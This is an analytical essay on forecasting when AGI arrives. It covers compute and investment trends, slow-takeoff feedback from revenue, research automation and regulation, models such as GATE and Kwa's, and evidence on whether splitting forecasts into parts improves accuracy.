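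Growth from a new method may also be temporary. Reinforcement learning used only a tiny fraction of training compute in 2024, so companies could expand it much faster than total training compute. It now uses most of that compute, so it can grow only about as fast as the total. Kokotajlo expected this to slow progress back towards its long-run average. 80,000 Hours expected at least one more new method by 2030, but it assumed that computing power and research talent would keep growing.

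Better algorithms are another reason to expect a milder slowdown, since Nesov's 2,000-fold figure covers only raw compute. 80,000 Hours estimated that training compute was growing fourfold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute was growing twelvefold. If compute growth fell to 1.4-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute would still grow 4.2-fold. Measured in orders of magnitude per year, growth in effective compute would fall by about 40%, compared with about three-quarters for raw compute, so the hazard rate would also fall less.

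Algorithms may not keep improving at that rate if compute for experiments grows more slowly, which is why the delays Whitfill and colleagues calculated are so long. But the effect might not be immediate. One commenter on Nesov's post guessed that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, the rate of algorithmic progress would take two or three years to halve. The commenter expected a sharp slowdown in compute by 2029 to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032.

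Spending has also passed earlier limits, as the comparison with Davidson's scenarios shows. In 2024, chip manufacturers and investors reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure. 80,000 Hours thought trillions of dollars in revenue could make investment on that scale affordable. That much money could also relieve some shortages. TSMC had spent only $150 billion on new equipment and factories over five years, so its customers could pay for a much larger expansion. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it.

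These are good reasons to doubt any exact date for a slowdown, but weaker reasons to expect growth to continue for decades. A 500-fold increase from GPT-3's budget was possible partly because that budget was so small. The same increase from $2.5 billion would bring the cost of a single training run to over $1 trillion. At the earlier ratio of data centre cost to training cost, the data centre would cost over $12 trillion, more than a tenth of the world's current annual output.

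Even a short delay in the slowdown would matter, however. If compute kept growing 3.55-fold a year for three years longer than Nesov expected, developers would gain 1.65 orders of magnitude of compute in that time. At 1.4-fold a year, the same gain would take more than 11 years.

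## What changes if takeoff is slow?

In his reply to *My current framework for thinking about AGI timelines*, Aird also guessed that effort and conditions matter more under a "slow" or "moderate" takeoff. He found it easy to imagine funding, interest and regulation changing once AI starts to have major effects.

Over a long horizon, events unrelated to AI, such as a war or a recession, can change funding, but in a slow takeoff AI itself changes funding too. Useful input X(t) then depends partly on what AI can already do, so a forecaster can't project X first and then estimate the point on that path at which AGI arrives.

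### Why takeoff might be slow

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) gives the best-known argument for a slow takeoff. Its first premise is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build a system slightly worse than AGI before anyone builds AGI. Its second premise is that this system would change the world almost as much as AGI would. If both are true, AGI will arrive in an economy that weaker systems have already transformed.

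By Christiano's definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% recently, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by ordinary standards. The post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects to the word for this reason. "Slow" here means smooth, and a smooth takeoff could take less time than a sudden one.

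Christiano thought the strongest objection to slow takeoff was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzee brains are fairly similar to ours, yet chimpanzees have built almost nothing. If a slightly worse AGI is like a chimpanzee, it will be nearly useless, and the last improvement will change everything at once. He replied that evolution never selected chimpanzees for their ability to do science, whereas developers will try to make every system useful. This describes developers' aims well, but it doesn't show that they will succeed at every stage.

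Past economic growth offers weak support for a smooth path. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) looks at estimates of world output going back to 5000 BC, in which every doubling took more than a third as long as the one before. Growth therefore never sped up as abruptly as a fast takeoff would require. But AI Impacts found a possible jump of more than fourfold around the agricultural revolution, where the data begin.

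### The gap before AGI

To measure how much weaker systems can do before AGI exists, Davidson compared AGI with an AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighting each task by how much people earned doing it in 2020. "Readily" means that adapting the work to AI would be profitable and take less than a year. The *effective FLOP gap* is how many times more effective compute AGI needs than the 20% system. (A FLOP is a single calculation.) His best guess for the gap was 10,000.

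The evidence for that number is thin. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and training a model three times as large on three times as much data takes roughly ten times the compute, so the gap could be as small as one order of magnitude. It could be much larger based on Cotra's effective horizon length, the amount of experience in one data point. If AI could learn the first 20% of tasks from one-second data points but AGI needed year-long ones, the gap would be a factor of about 30 million. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* ranks the gap second only to the requirement for AGI itself among inputs that are both very important and very uncertain.

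In one of Davidson's illustrations, effective compute roughly triples each year, so a 10,000-fold gap would take more than eight years to cross. But he expected growth to speed up along the way, and gave about even odds that crossing the gap would take less than three years if AGI arrives this century.

#### A slower takeoff can mean an earlier AGI

Suppose AGI requires a million times today's effective compute. Effective compute grows tenfold a year at first, then a hundredfold a year once AI can do 20% of tasks, because such a system brings in extra money and helps with research.

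If the gap is 10,000, the 20% system needs 100 times today's effective compute and arrives in year 2. The remaining 10,000-fold increase takes another two years, so AGI arrives in year 4. If the gap is 100, the 20% system arrives in year 4 and AGI in year 5. Takeoff lasts one year instead of two, but AGI comes a year later because weaker systems had less time to help. Davidson found the same pattern in his full model, where shortening takeoff by two years delayed AGI by three when the requirement for AGI was held fixed.

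The result reverses if the forecaster holds the date of the 20% system fixed instead. If that system arrives in year 2 in both cases, AGI arrives in year 4 with the larger gap and in year 3 with the smaller one. Someone who estimates difficulty from the brain, as Cotra did, has a fixed requirement for AGI and should expect AGI sooner if takeoff is slower. Forecasters who judge mostly from current systems have a better idea of when AI will do 20% of tasks, so a slower takeoff should make them expect AGI later.

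### How AI changes effort and conditions

A forecast for a slow takeoff has to allow for three kinds of feedback:

- **Investment.** More capable AI earns more money, or promises to, and developers can spend more on the next system.
- **Research automation.** AI does part of the work of improving AI.
- **Restraint.** Alarming abilities or accidents lead governments and companies to restrict AI development.

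The first raises effort. The second, research done by AI systems, is harder to classify because developers pay for the chips those systems run on. If the forecaster already counts those chips as effort, she should treat the AI's work as making effort more productive. Restraint can reduce both effort and how much that effort achieves.

The *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes a takeoff in AI's capabilities from a takeoff in its impact on the world. Research automation depends only on capabilities, since a developer can use a system internally before releasing it. Revenue also depends on impact, because customers have to adopt the system and pay for it. If firms are slow to adopt AI, research automation could be well under way before much of the revenue arrives.

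### When revenue pays for the next system

World output is about $100 trillion a year, and about half of it goes to workers. On that basis, Davidson estimated that AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks could add about $10 trillion a year. By autumn 2026, customers were paying for frontier AI at a rate of about $100 billion a year, or 0.2% of what workers earn in his calculation. AI is presumably worth more to customers than they pay for it, but most of the revenue a slow takeoff could bring was still to come.

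A simple example shows what this feedback does to a forecast. Suppose cheaper chips and better algorithms together add 0.4 orders of magnitude to effective compute each year. Developers spend a fixed share of their revenue on training, and each tenfold increase in effective compute raises revenue about threefold, or half an order of magnitude. If g is the total growth of effective compute, spending grows by 0.5g, so

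g = 0.4 + 0.5g

which gives g = 0.8. Spending contributes half of the growth, but only because chips and algorithms are improving too.

If chips and algorithms improve only half as fast, adding 0.2 a year, AI also improves more slowly. Revenue then grows more slowly, spending growth falls from 0.4 to 0.2, and g falls to 0.4. A forecaster who changed her estimate for chips and algorithms but left spending growth at 0.4 would have predicted 0.6. She would have understood what chip prices and budgets each mean, but she should not have forecast them separately, because spending depends on how fast AI improves.

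If each tenfold increase in effective compute raised revenue tenfold, the equation would have no solution. Growth would keep accelerating until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it.

Real investors invest because they expect returns, sometimes long before customers pay. Davidson accounted for this by assuming that investment would rise faster once enough people recognised what AI could do. He considered it a significant weakness that he didn't derive this increase from the profits firms could expect.

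#### GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) fills that gap. It is an *integrated assessment model*, which joins a model of a technology to a model of the economy, and it has three parts:

1. Investment in chips, data centres and research produces effective compute.
2. Effective compute determines what share of work tasks AI can do and how many "digital workers" are available to do them.
3. AI, human workers and other capital produce output, and some of the output goes back into AI.

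An imaginary planner decides how much the economy consumes and how much it invests in AI and in everything else. The planner tries to maximise the total value of consumption over time, counting future consumption for less. If better AI is about to automate valuable work, investing in it pays more, so the planner invests earlier. But expanding too quickly is expensive, so the planner doesn't build all the data centres at once. The planner must also divide computing power between training better systems and running existing ones.

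The same investment can improve conditions as well as raise effort. In *GATE*, spending on hardware research makes chips more efficient, so later budgets buy more computation. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set of slides on Davidson's framework, describes a similar loop in which AI automates chip research, computing power gets cheaper and developers can train better AI. A forecaster might reasonably treat chip prices as independent of AI progress earlier in a timeline, but during a slow takeoff AI may be one of the main reasons those prices fall. Conditions can also get worse as AI expands, and *GATE* allows for limits on energy and for the heat that very large amounts of computation would release.

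The planner is the least realistic part of the model. In the basic version, it knows the future perfectly. Users can make it uncertain about how much computing power automation requires and let it learn from results, which Epoch AI expected to reduce investment. They can also make it ignore some of the benefits that research brings to the rest of society, as private companies tend to. Even with these settings, the model mostly shows how much investment would be worthwhile, and investors have sometimes spent much more or much less. The model also leaves out limits on training data and any productivity growth that doesn't come from AI, so progress in other fields can't help or hinder developers.

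### When AI does the research

Kwa's eight-parameter model has no such link between AI and investment. In his note for METR, he pointed out that the model leaves out effects on the wider economy that feed back into AI progress. But it makes the effect of research automation easy to see, because all of it comes from one term, L/(1 − f).

L is human labour and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. As f rises, more people are available for each remaining task. Research speed increases proportionally less than the labour on each task, because research also needs computing power for experiments. Kwa accounts for this by raising the labour term to a power, α. His assumptions imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35. If α is 0.25, doubling labour multiplies research speed by 2^0.25, or about 1.2.

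| Share of tasks AI does | Labour on each remaining task | Research speed, α = 0.1 | Research speed, α = 0.25 | Research speed, α = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.07 | 1.19 | 1.27 |
| 90% | 10 times | 1.26 | 1.78 | 2.24 |
| 99% | 100 times | 1.58 | 3.16 | 5.01 |

These figures hold computing power and the current level of software fixed. They explain why people can report large gains from AI without much visible effect on overall progress. If coders work four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff reported on average in April 2026, and all other research labour speeds up as much, an α of 0.25 means that research as a whole becomes only about 1.4 times as fast.

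Davidson expected a larger speed-up than Kwa did from the same amount of automation. He guessed that when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in the wider economy, it might do 40% of those in AI research and speed up progress 1.8-fold. With an α of 0.25, Kwa's term gives 1.14 for the same 40%. They differ mainly in how much they assume a shortage of computing power for experiments holds researchers back, and neither had good data on that.

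#### Can the loop sustain itself?

Each improvement in software makes AI more capable, which automates more research and speeds up the next improvement. But the next improvement is also harder to find. Whether research can keep accelerating without more chips or people depends on which effect is larger.

In Kwa's model, a forecaster can compare the two directly. Suppose software efficiency rises by 1%.

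1. Further improvements get harder to find, which lowers the growth rate of software by β%.
2. Effective compute also rises by 1%. This increases the labour on each remaining task by v × f%, where v is how quickly capability turns into automation.
3. The extra labour raises the growth rate by α × v × f%.

The loop sustains itself only if α × v × f is greater than β. Even at the most favourable end of Kwa's ranges, with α at 0.35, v at 0.67 and nearly all tasks automated, the product is about 0.23, which is below his lowest value for β, 0.3. Software progress would therefore always slow down eventually if the number of chips and people stayed fixed.

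Kwa built his model to be cautious and didn't include *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, as a separate ability. The AI Futures Model does include it, and can produce a takeoff in which AI with superhuman taste keeps speeding up its own improvement. The two models give different results for this feedback loop largely because of how they handle research taste, which nobody has measured well.

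A loop that can't sustain itself can still have a huge effect while people keep adding computing power. In most of Kwa's simulations, research output rises 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. He found that growth in computing power contributed more to this than growth in labour, including the labour that automation frees up. On these assumptions, a halt in data-centre construction would slow AI progress considerably, even after AI had taken over most of the research.

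#### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the loop was not yet self-sustaining, but the AI companies' own figures show that it was growing quickly. In a post that month on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

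Leading a piece of work isn't the same as automating it. But if the 26% did count as automated, labour on the remaining tasks would rise by 35%, and research would become about 8% faster with an α of 0.25. So who does the work can change very quickly while progress speeds up only slightly.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The technology writer Ramez Naam argued in *Where’s the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that OpenAI's models had made no clear progress on the company's real research tasks.

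The best sign of a strong loop is probably METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. That measures the speed of progress rather than the share of work AI does. But Anthropic presumably also had more chips and researchers by then, and the estimate doesn't separate their contribution from Claude's. To separate them, Anthropic would have to show how fast research went with the same chips and staff but an older model.

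### When AI provokes restraint

None of the three models includes the third feedback. In Kwa's model, human labour and computing power follow preset paths that AI doesn't affect. In *GATE*, energy and the cost of expanding can hold AI back, but the model doesn't generate new restrictions when AI becomes dangerous. Epoch AI suggested extending it to study taxes, subsidies and labour-market rules, but a user would have to decide when those policies apply.

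In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson expected regulation to slow the use of AI in the wider economy, but he didn't expect it to cause large delays in AI research or chip manufacturing, where AI helps improve AI. His model therefore leaves regulation out of this feedback loop.

That assumption seemed safer in 2023 than it does now that OpenAI and Anthropic have paused some of their own training in 2026, though those pauses lasted only weeks. Rules about the use of AI can also slow research indirectly. In the revenue example above, suppose a law restricts AI in medicine and finance, so that a tenfold increase in effective compute raises revenue by 0.25 orders of magnitude instead of 0.5. Growth then falls from 0.8 to 0.53 orders of magnitude a year, which slows AI development by a third even though the law doesn't mention AI development.

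A forecaster who wants to include restraint has to decide what triggers it. Suppose AGI needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, which grows tenfold a year, so AGI arrives in year 4. She expects a law that will halve the growth rate, measured in orders of magnitude per year. If she assumes the law takes effect in year 4, it won't delay AGI. But perhaps legislators will act when AI reaches an alarming level of ability, say at 100 times today's effective compute. The law then takes effect in year 2 and AGI arrives in year 6. Faster investment would bring both AGI and the law forward, so it would speed up AGI by less than if the law's date were fixed.

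The *Takeoff speeds report* observes that a slow takeoff leaves more time for clear evidence of danger to appear, with more people paying attention. This makes restraint more likely. But a slow takeoff also gives AI more time to spread around the world. Restraint by one government is then less effective, because capable developers may be working in many other countries.

### Forecasting the three together

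Difficulty, effort and conditions still mean different things in a slow takeoff. A shortage of electricity is still a condition even if AI companies caused it, and a regulator can still relieve it without changing anybody's budget. But separate probability distributions for the three would leave out how each affects the others.

A forecaster can instead simulate many possible futures one year at a time. For each future, she picks a requirement for AGI and a gap between AGI and weaker systems. She works out what AI can do in the first year, how much money and research help that brings, and how likely it is to provoke restrictions. These results determine the next year's useful input, and she repeats the calculation until AGI arrives. Difficulty affects the date in two ways, because it sets how far developers have to go and how soon weaker systems begin to help or alarm people.

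Some changes won't fit into any such simulation. Kokotajlo suggested brainstorming specific ways the world might change before advanced AGI, then checking one's reasoning against the list. For each change, a forecaster could ask whether it would affect budgets, what a budget buys, or both.

This matters much less if takeoff is fast. Suppose only six months pass between AI that has little effect and AGI. A new data centre usually takes one to two years to build, so money that arrives after the first impressive results couldn't pay for one in time. Most legislatures would also need longer than six months to respond. So effort and conditions would stay close to what they were before takeoff began.

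Effort and conditions could still change somewhat during a fast takeoff. Davidson thought that if takeoff took less than a year, developers would scale up mainly by using a larger fraction of the world's existing chips for training. Software research can speed up within weeks, and a company can stop a training run in a day. Feedbacks that depend on decisions inside a few companies would therefore still work, but those that depend on construction or legislation would be too slow.

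Even if takeoff is fast, AGI might be decades away, with AI remaining a fairly ordinary industry until then. The forecaster would still need to predict budgets, chip prices and wars over those decades, but she wouldn't need a model of how AI changes the economy.

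## Does separating the factors improve forecasts?

Simulating difficulty, effort and conditions together takes dozens of guesses, any of which could be wrong, whereas naming a year takes only one. Researchers have tested whether the extra guesses improve accuracy by asking some people to estimate a quantity directly and others to estimate its parts.

### Experiments on splitting an estimate

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 students questions such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half answered directly. The others estimated components such as the population, the share of people who smoked and how much each smoker used, and the researchers combined these estimates. On the tobacco question, 64% of the direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20%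 of the combined estimates. Splitting the question did worse in only one of 13 comparisons, and it helped most on the questions that students knew least about.

A larger experiment was less encouraging. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave ten problems to 280 people who had answered a newspaper advertisement. Six of the correct answers had at least seven digits, and the other four had at most four. The researchers measured error as a ratio, so an answer ten times too high or ten times too low has an error of 10, and a perfect answer has an error of 1. These are the average errors for seven of the problems:

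| Quantity | Error when estimated directly | Error when estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 4.9 | 47 |
| American presidents so far | 1.2 | 1.4 |

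Splitting reduced the error on five of the six large numbers and increased it on three of the four small ones. MacGregor and Armstrong described the gain on the large numbers as roughly 20-fold, but they subtracted one error ratio from the other to get that figure. Dividing the ratios gives a median improvement of about fourfold. Only three of the five gains were statistically significant.

The Argentina question shows how splitting an estimate can make it less accurate. People disagreed as much about each part as about the whole, and their errors in the parts weren't independent. Multiplying the parts can compound such errors. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high. MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting works best when the whole is hard to estimate, the parts are easier, and errors in the parts don't tend to go in the same direction.

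AGI forecasts meet the first condition because they involve a very large and uncertain quantity. Cotra's report puts the computation needed to train a transformative model at a number with about 30 digits or more, and its candidate estimates differ by many orders of magnitude. The second condition, that the factors are easier to estimate than the date, holds for some factors more than others. Forecasters can estimate next year's computing power fairly well, but difficulty may be no easier to estimate than the date.

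The third condition is a problem for anyone with strong views about AI. An enthusiast may underestimate difficulty, overestimate future budgets and dismiss the risk of regulation, and all three errors make the forecast too early. Suppose she multiplies three estimates together, each with a typical error of half an order of magnitude. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical error in the product is about 0.9 orders of magnitude. If they always go in the same direction, it is 1.5. A direct estimate with a typical error of one order of magnitude would be less accurate than the product if the errors are independent, but more accurate if they always go in the same direction.

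Splitting may not help forecasters judge their own uncertainty either. Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer*, asked people for probability distributions instead of single numbers, which is closer to what an AGI forecaster must produce. Splitting didn't significantly improve the medians or the calibration of the distributions, whether the experimenters or the participants chose the parts. It mainly changed the direction of the errors, as people tended to guess too low when they estimated directly and too high when they split the estimate into parts.

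### Does splitting help to forecast events?

All of these experiments used questions about quantities that somebody could already look up, but forecasters often split an uncertain event into steps and multiply their probabilities. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* argues that research gives little support for this method. The post quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and others, who found that few studies had compared split forecasts with a control group. Some of the successes came from separating a series of past figures into a trend, seasonal changes and random variation, which is very different from multiplying the probabilities of one-off events.

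In a newer test, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI forecasters answer 1,499 generated questions about events in late 2025, such as court cases and government policy (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*). They used the *Brier score*, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. On a subset of the questions, splitting each one into sub-questions improved the score from 0.141 to 0.132. Changing the forecasting model could matter more, since GPT-5 scored 0.149 on the generated questions and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134.

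Bosse and colleagues treated the sub-questions as extra research effort, so the gain may come from the added research rather than from splitting the question. One commenter on *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* had the same worry about studies of people, who probably think longer when they have to answer in parts. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, the most accurate participant in a small tournament says his method is to break questions down, but he might have done as well without it.

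### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an entry in an Open Philanthropy essay contest, gives one of the most detailed breakdowns of an AGI forecast. It lists ten things that would all have to happen by 2043. Its definition of transformative AGI is demanding, requiring AI that can do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, at human cost or less. The contest's judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at about 10% to 45%.

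| Group | What has to happen by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Somebody invents the algorithms | 60% |
| Software | AGI can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Hardware | Running AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% |
| Hardware | Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% |
| Hardware | Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
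| Sociopolitical | Regulation doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Sociopolitical | Delays caused by AI itself don't prevent it | 90% |
| Sociopolitical | War doesn't prevent it | 70% |
| Sociopolitical | Pandemics don't prevent it | 90% |
| Sociopolitical | Economic depressions don't prevent it | 95% |

Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4%. The hardware steps lower the forecast most, so they are the most important ones to check. They multiply to only 4.4%, compared with 24% for the software steps and 38% for the sociopolitical ones. Even if nothing could go wrong politically or economically, the forecast would rise only to 1.1%.

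The lowest probability, 16% for running costs, depends heavily on the estimated difficulty of AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the human brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 calculations a second, at least 100,000 times Cotra's central estimate. They gave an 80% chance that AGI needs a rate within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, and combined this with a forecast that hardware would improve by at most about a hundredfold in 15 years. Someone who prefers Cotra's estimate would therefore give a probability much higher than 16%, even if she accepted their hardware forecast.

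#### The multiple-stage fallacy

In *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues against this kind of forecast in general. His example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. By the following March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied at most a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump a 75% chance of the nomination.

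Yudkowsky identified three common mistakes:

1. Forecasters don't raise the probabilities of later stages enough when they assume that the earlier ones succeeded.
2. They overlook other routes to the same result, so they count some stages as necessary when they aren't.
3. They avoid probabilities near 100%, so adding stages makes almost anything look unlikely.

The third mistake can be very large. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all ten is 35%. A cautious forecaster who says 70% each time will get less than 3%.

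Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated these objections. They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and invited readers to substitute their own. But they estimated each probability on the assumption that the earlier steps had happened, which changed several of the estimates. In a world on track for AGI, they expected chip factories and power plants to be built much faster, but also more regulation and a higher risk of war. On the objection about other routes, they replied that their steps were general enough to cover many kinds of AGI.

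Using conditional probabilities makes the multiplication valid, but the probabilities can still be wrong. The 46% for chips and power, for example, applies to a world where people have worked out how to run AGI for under $25 an hour and make cheap robots. Investors in that world would have far more reason to build factories than they do now. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders adjusted for this, but nobody has seen such a world, so it's hard to tell whether they adjusted enough.

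Small differences at each step also change the final forecast a great deal. The forecast's ten probabilities have a geometric mean of 58%. A mean of 79% would give a 10% chance of transformative AGI by 2043, and a mean of 92% would give 45%, the top of the judges' range.

Yudkowsky's second mistake is harder to avoid for delays than for inventions. Suppose AGI is on course for 2036, and a war and a depression would each delay it by four years. Either one alone would delay AGI to 2040, but both would delay it to 2044, past the 2043 deadline. If each has an independent 30% chance, the chance of missing the deadline is 9%. A forecaster who assumed that AGI by 2043 required avoiding both would put that chance at 51%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders partly allowed for this by estimating a 10% chance of a depression but subtracting only 5%, because they thought half of all depressions wouldn't delay AGI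 past 2043. A model that tracks useful input year by year does this more naturally, because it adds up the delays and compares the arrival date with the deadline.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive stages works well when forecasters can measure each step, so Yudkowsky's description of it as "a doomed methodology" seems too strong. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, jefftk (2016) pointed out that people often use the method to predict what share of potential customers will buy something. A company can correct those estimates by counting how many people complete each step, but AGI forecasters have no comparable record of past cases. jefftk, whose own stage-by-stage estimate Yudkowsky had criticised, agreed that it's very hard to imagine having already seen several surprising steps succeed. He asked for more examples, because two alleged failures couldn't show whether the method usually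 helps.

### Finding out why a forecast changed

Separating the factors can also help forecasters update later, even if the first forecast is no better. Davidson's takeoff model predicted AGI in 2040 with his original settings. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that computing power and algorithms have improved faster than he expected. With the newer figures, the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

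Two of the model's input estimates were too low, so users could correct them and keep the rest. If Davidson had published only the year 2040, a reader in 2025 would have known that AI was advancing quickly but not how far to move the date. The new dates can't be checked until AGI arrives, and the model's estimate of difficulty could still be too high or too low.

A model can also connect its parts incorrectly. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, along with a forecast for a *superhuman coder*, an AI as productive as a company would be with 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best one and working 30 times as fast. With its parameters set to their medians, the original model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 if time horizons grew superexponentially, or September 2028 if they grew exponentially. The December 2025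 model predicted December 2031.

The team broke down the five-year difference from the earlier date:

| What changed | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| How much AI speeds up research before it reaches the milestone | 2 years |
| Including computing power for experiments, not just labour | 1 year |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Other parameters, mostly about time horizons | 1 year |

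About three of the five years come from remodelling how research works. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, software would go on improving twice as fast forever, although each improvement makes the next one harder to find. It also overestimated how much AI systems well short of a superhuman coder would speed up research, and about half of that overestimate came from a programming bug. New data mattered much less. Time horizons at 80% reliability had grown more slowly than the team expected, which accounted for about 0.6 years.

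This kind of error couldn't occur in the tobacco experiment, where the researchers gave participants a sensible set of parts and did the arithmetic for them, so the main uncertainty was about the numbers. In AGI forecasts, only a few links between the parts are true by definition, such as computing power equaling spending multiplied by computing power per dollar. Forecasters have to guess how AI assistance turns into faster research, and a wrong guess can distort the forecast even if every input is accurate.

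The detailed model at least let the team find its mistakes and estimate how much each one mattered. The original model gave December 2028 with Lifland's settings, but he put his own median at 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown flaws.

### Thirty-three parameters, eight or a trend line

If the links between parts can be wrong, a model with fewer links might be safer. Three forecasts made between December 2025 and February 2026 differ greatly in complexity but give similar dates:

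| Forecast | Numbers to set | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model with Lifland's settings | 33 | Automated Coder | Late 2030 |
| Kwa's model | 8 | AI does 99% of AI research and development | 2032 |
| Revenue trend | 2 | AI earns $100 trillion a year | End of 2031 |

In his note for METR, Kwa concluded that the larger model's conclusions are "fairly robust to simplifications". That is some evidence that most of the 33 parameters aren't needed to get a rough date. But he based his model on the larger one, and computing power follows roughly the same path in both after 2030. He also took parameter values from other timeline models and from asking people he knew, so the two models could easily share errors.

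Kwa pointed out that a model with many parameters can be more sensitive to its assumptions and more prone to *overfitting*, which means matching chance patterns in past data that won't recur. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that only some of its parameter values are based on data and the rest are intuitive guesses. The extra parameters are useful to readers who also want to know how fast AI might advance once it has automated coding, which Kwa didn't think his own model could predict.

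The revenue forecast uses only current revenue (about $20 billion a year in late 2025) and its growth rate (about 4.1-fold a year), so it doesn't require estimating difficulty or modelling research. But the forecast date depends on that growth rate continuing. If revenue only tripled each year, it would reach $100 trillion in 2033, and if it doubled, in 2038. The team gave the calculation some weight but noted that every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually levelled off. The trend alone can't show when that will happen or how a chip shortage would affect growth.

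*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long as it has lasted already. METR's time horizons went back to 2019, so at the end of 2025 the rule supported extending the trend to about 2031. Beyond that, a forecaster would need some view of what keeps the trend going.

### Which forecasts have outcomes to score?

Almost none of these AGI dates, including Kurzweil's and Legg's, can be checked yet. An early forecast by the roboticist Hans Moravec has already failed. In 1988, he used the brain's computing power to predict AGI in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040.

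The forecast from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders can't be scored until 2043 unless transformative AGI arrives first. Its arrival by then would count heavily against their 0.4% estimate, but if it hasn't arrived, the result will barely distinguish 0.4% from the 10% given by the most sceptical judges. Evidence on some of their steps will come sooner, because people can track the price of robots and the cost of running AI.

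So far, forecasters have mostly been able to check the inputs to their forecasts. Davidson's figures for computing power and algorithms turned out too low, and the *AI 2027* estimate of growth in time horizons at 80% reliability turned out too high. These results show which numbers to change, but not whether separating the factors made forecasts more accurate. Kwa would have liked to test his model on data from before 2026, but there was probably too little research automation in those years.

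A direct comparison would take little time, at least for short-range forecasts. *The Evidence for Question Decomposition is Weak* suggests that four experienced forecasters could make 70 forecasts in under six hours, spending 20 minutes on each and choosing at random whether to split the question into parts. For AI, they could forecast quantities such as the cost of the largest training run or the price of computing power a year ahead. Giving both methods the same 20 minutes would prevent extra effort from looking like a benefit of splitting. The results would be weaker evidence about forecasts for 2050, where errors about growth have decades to add up.
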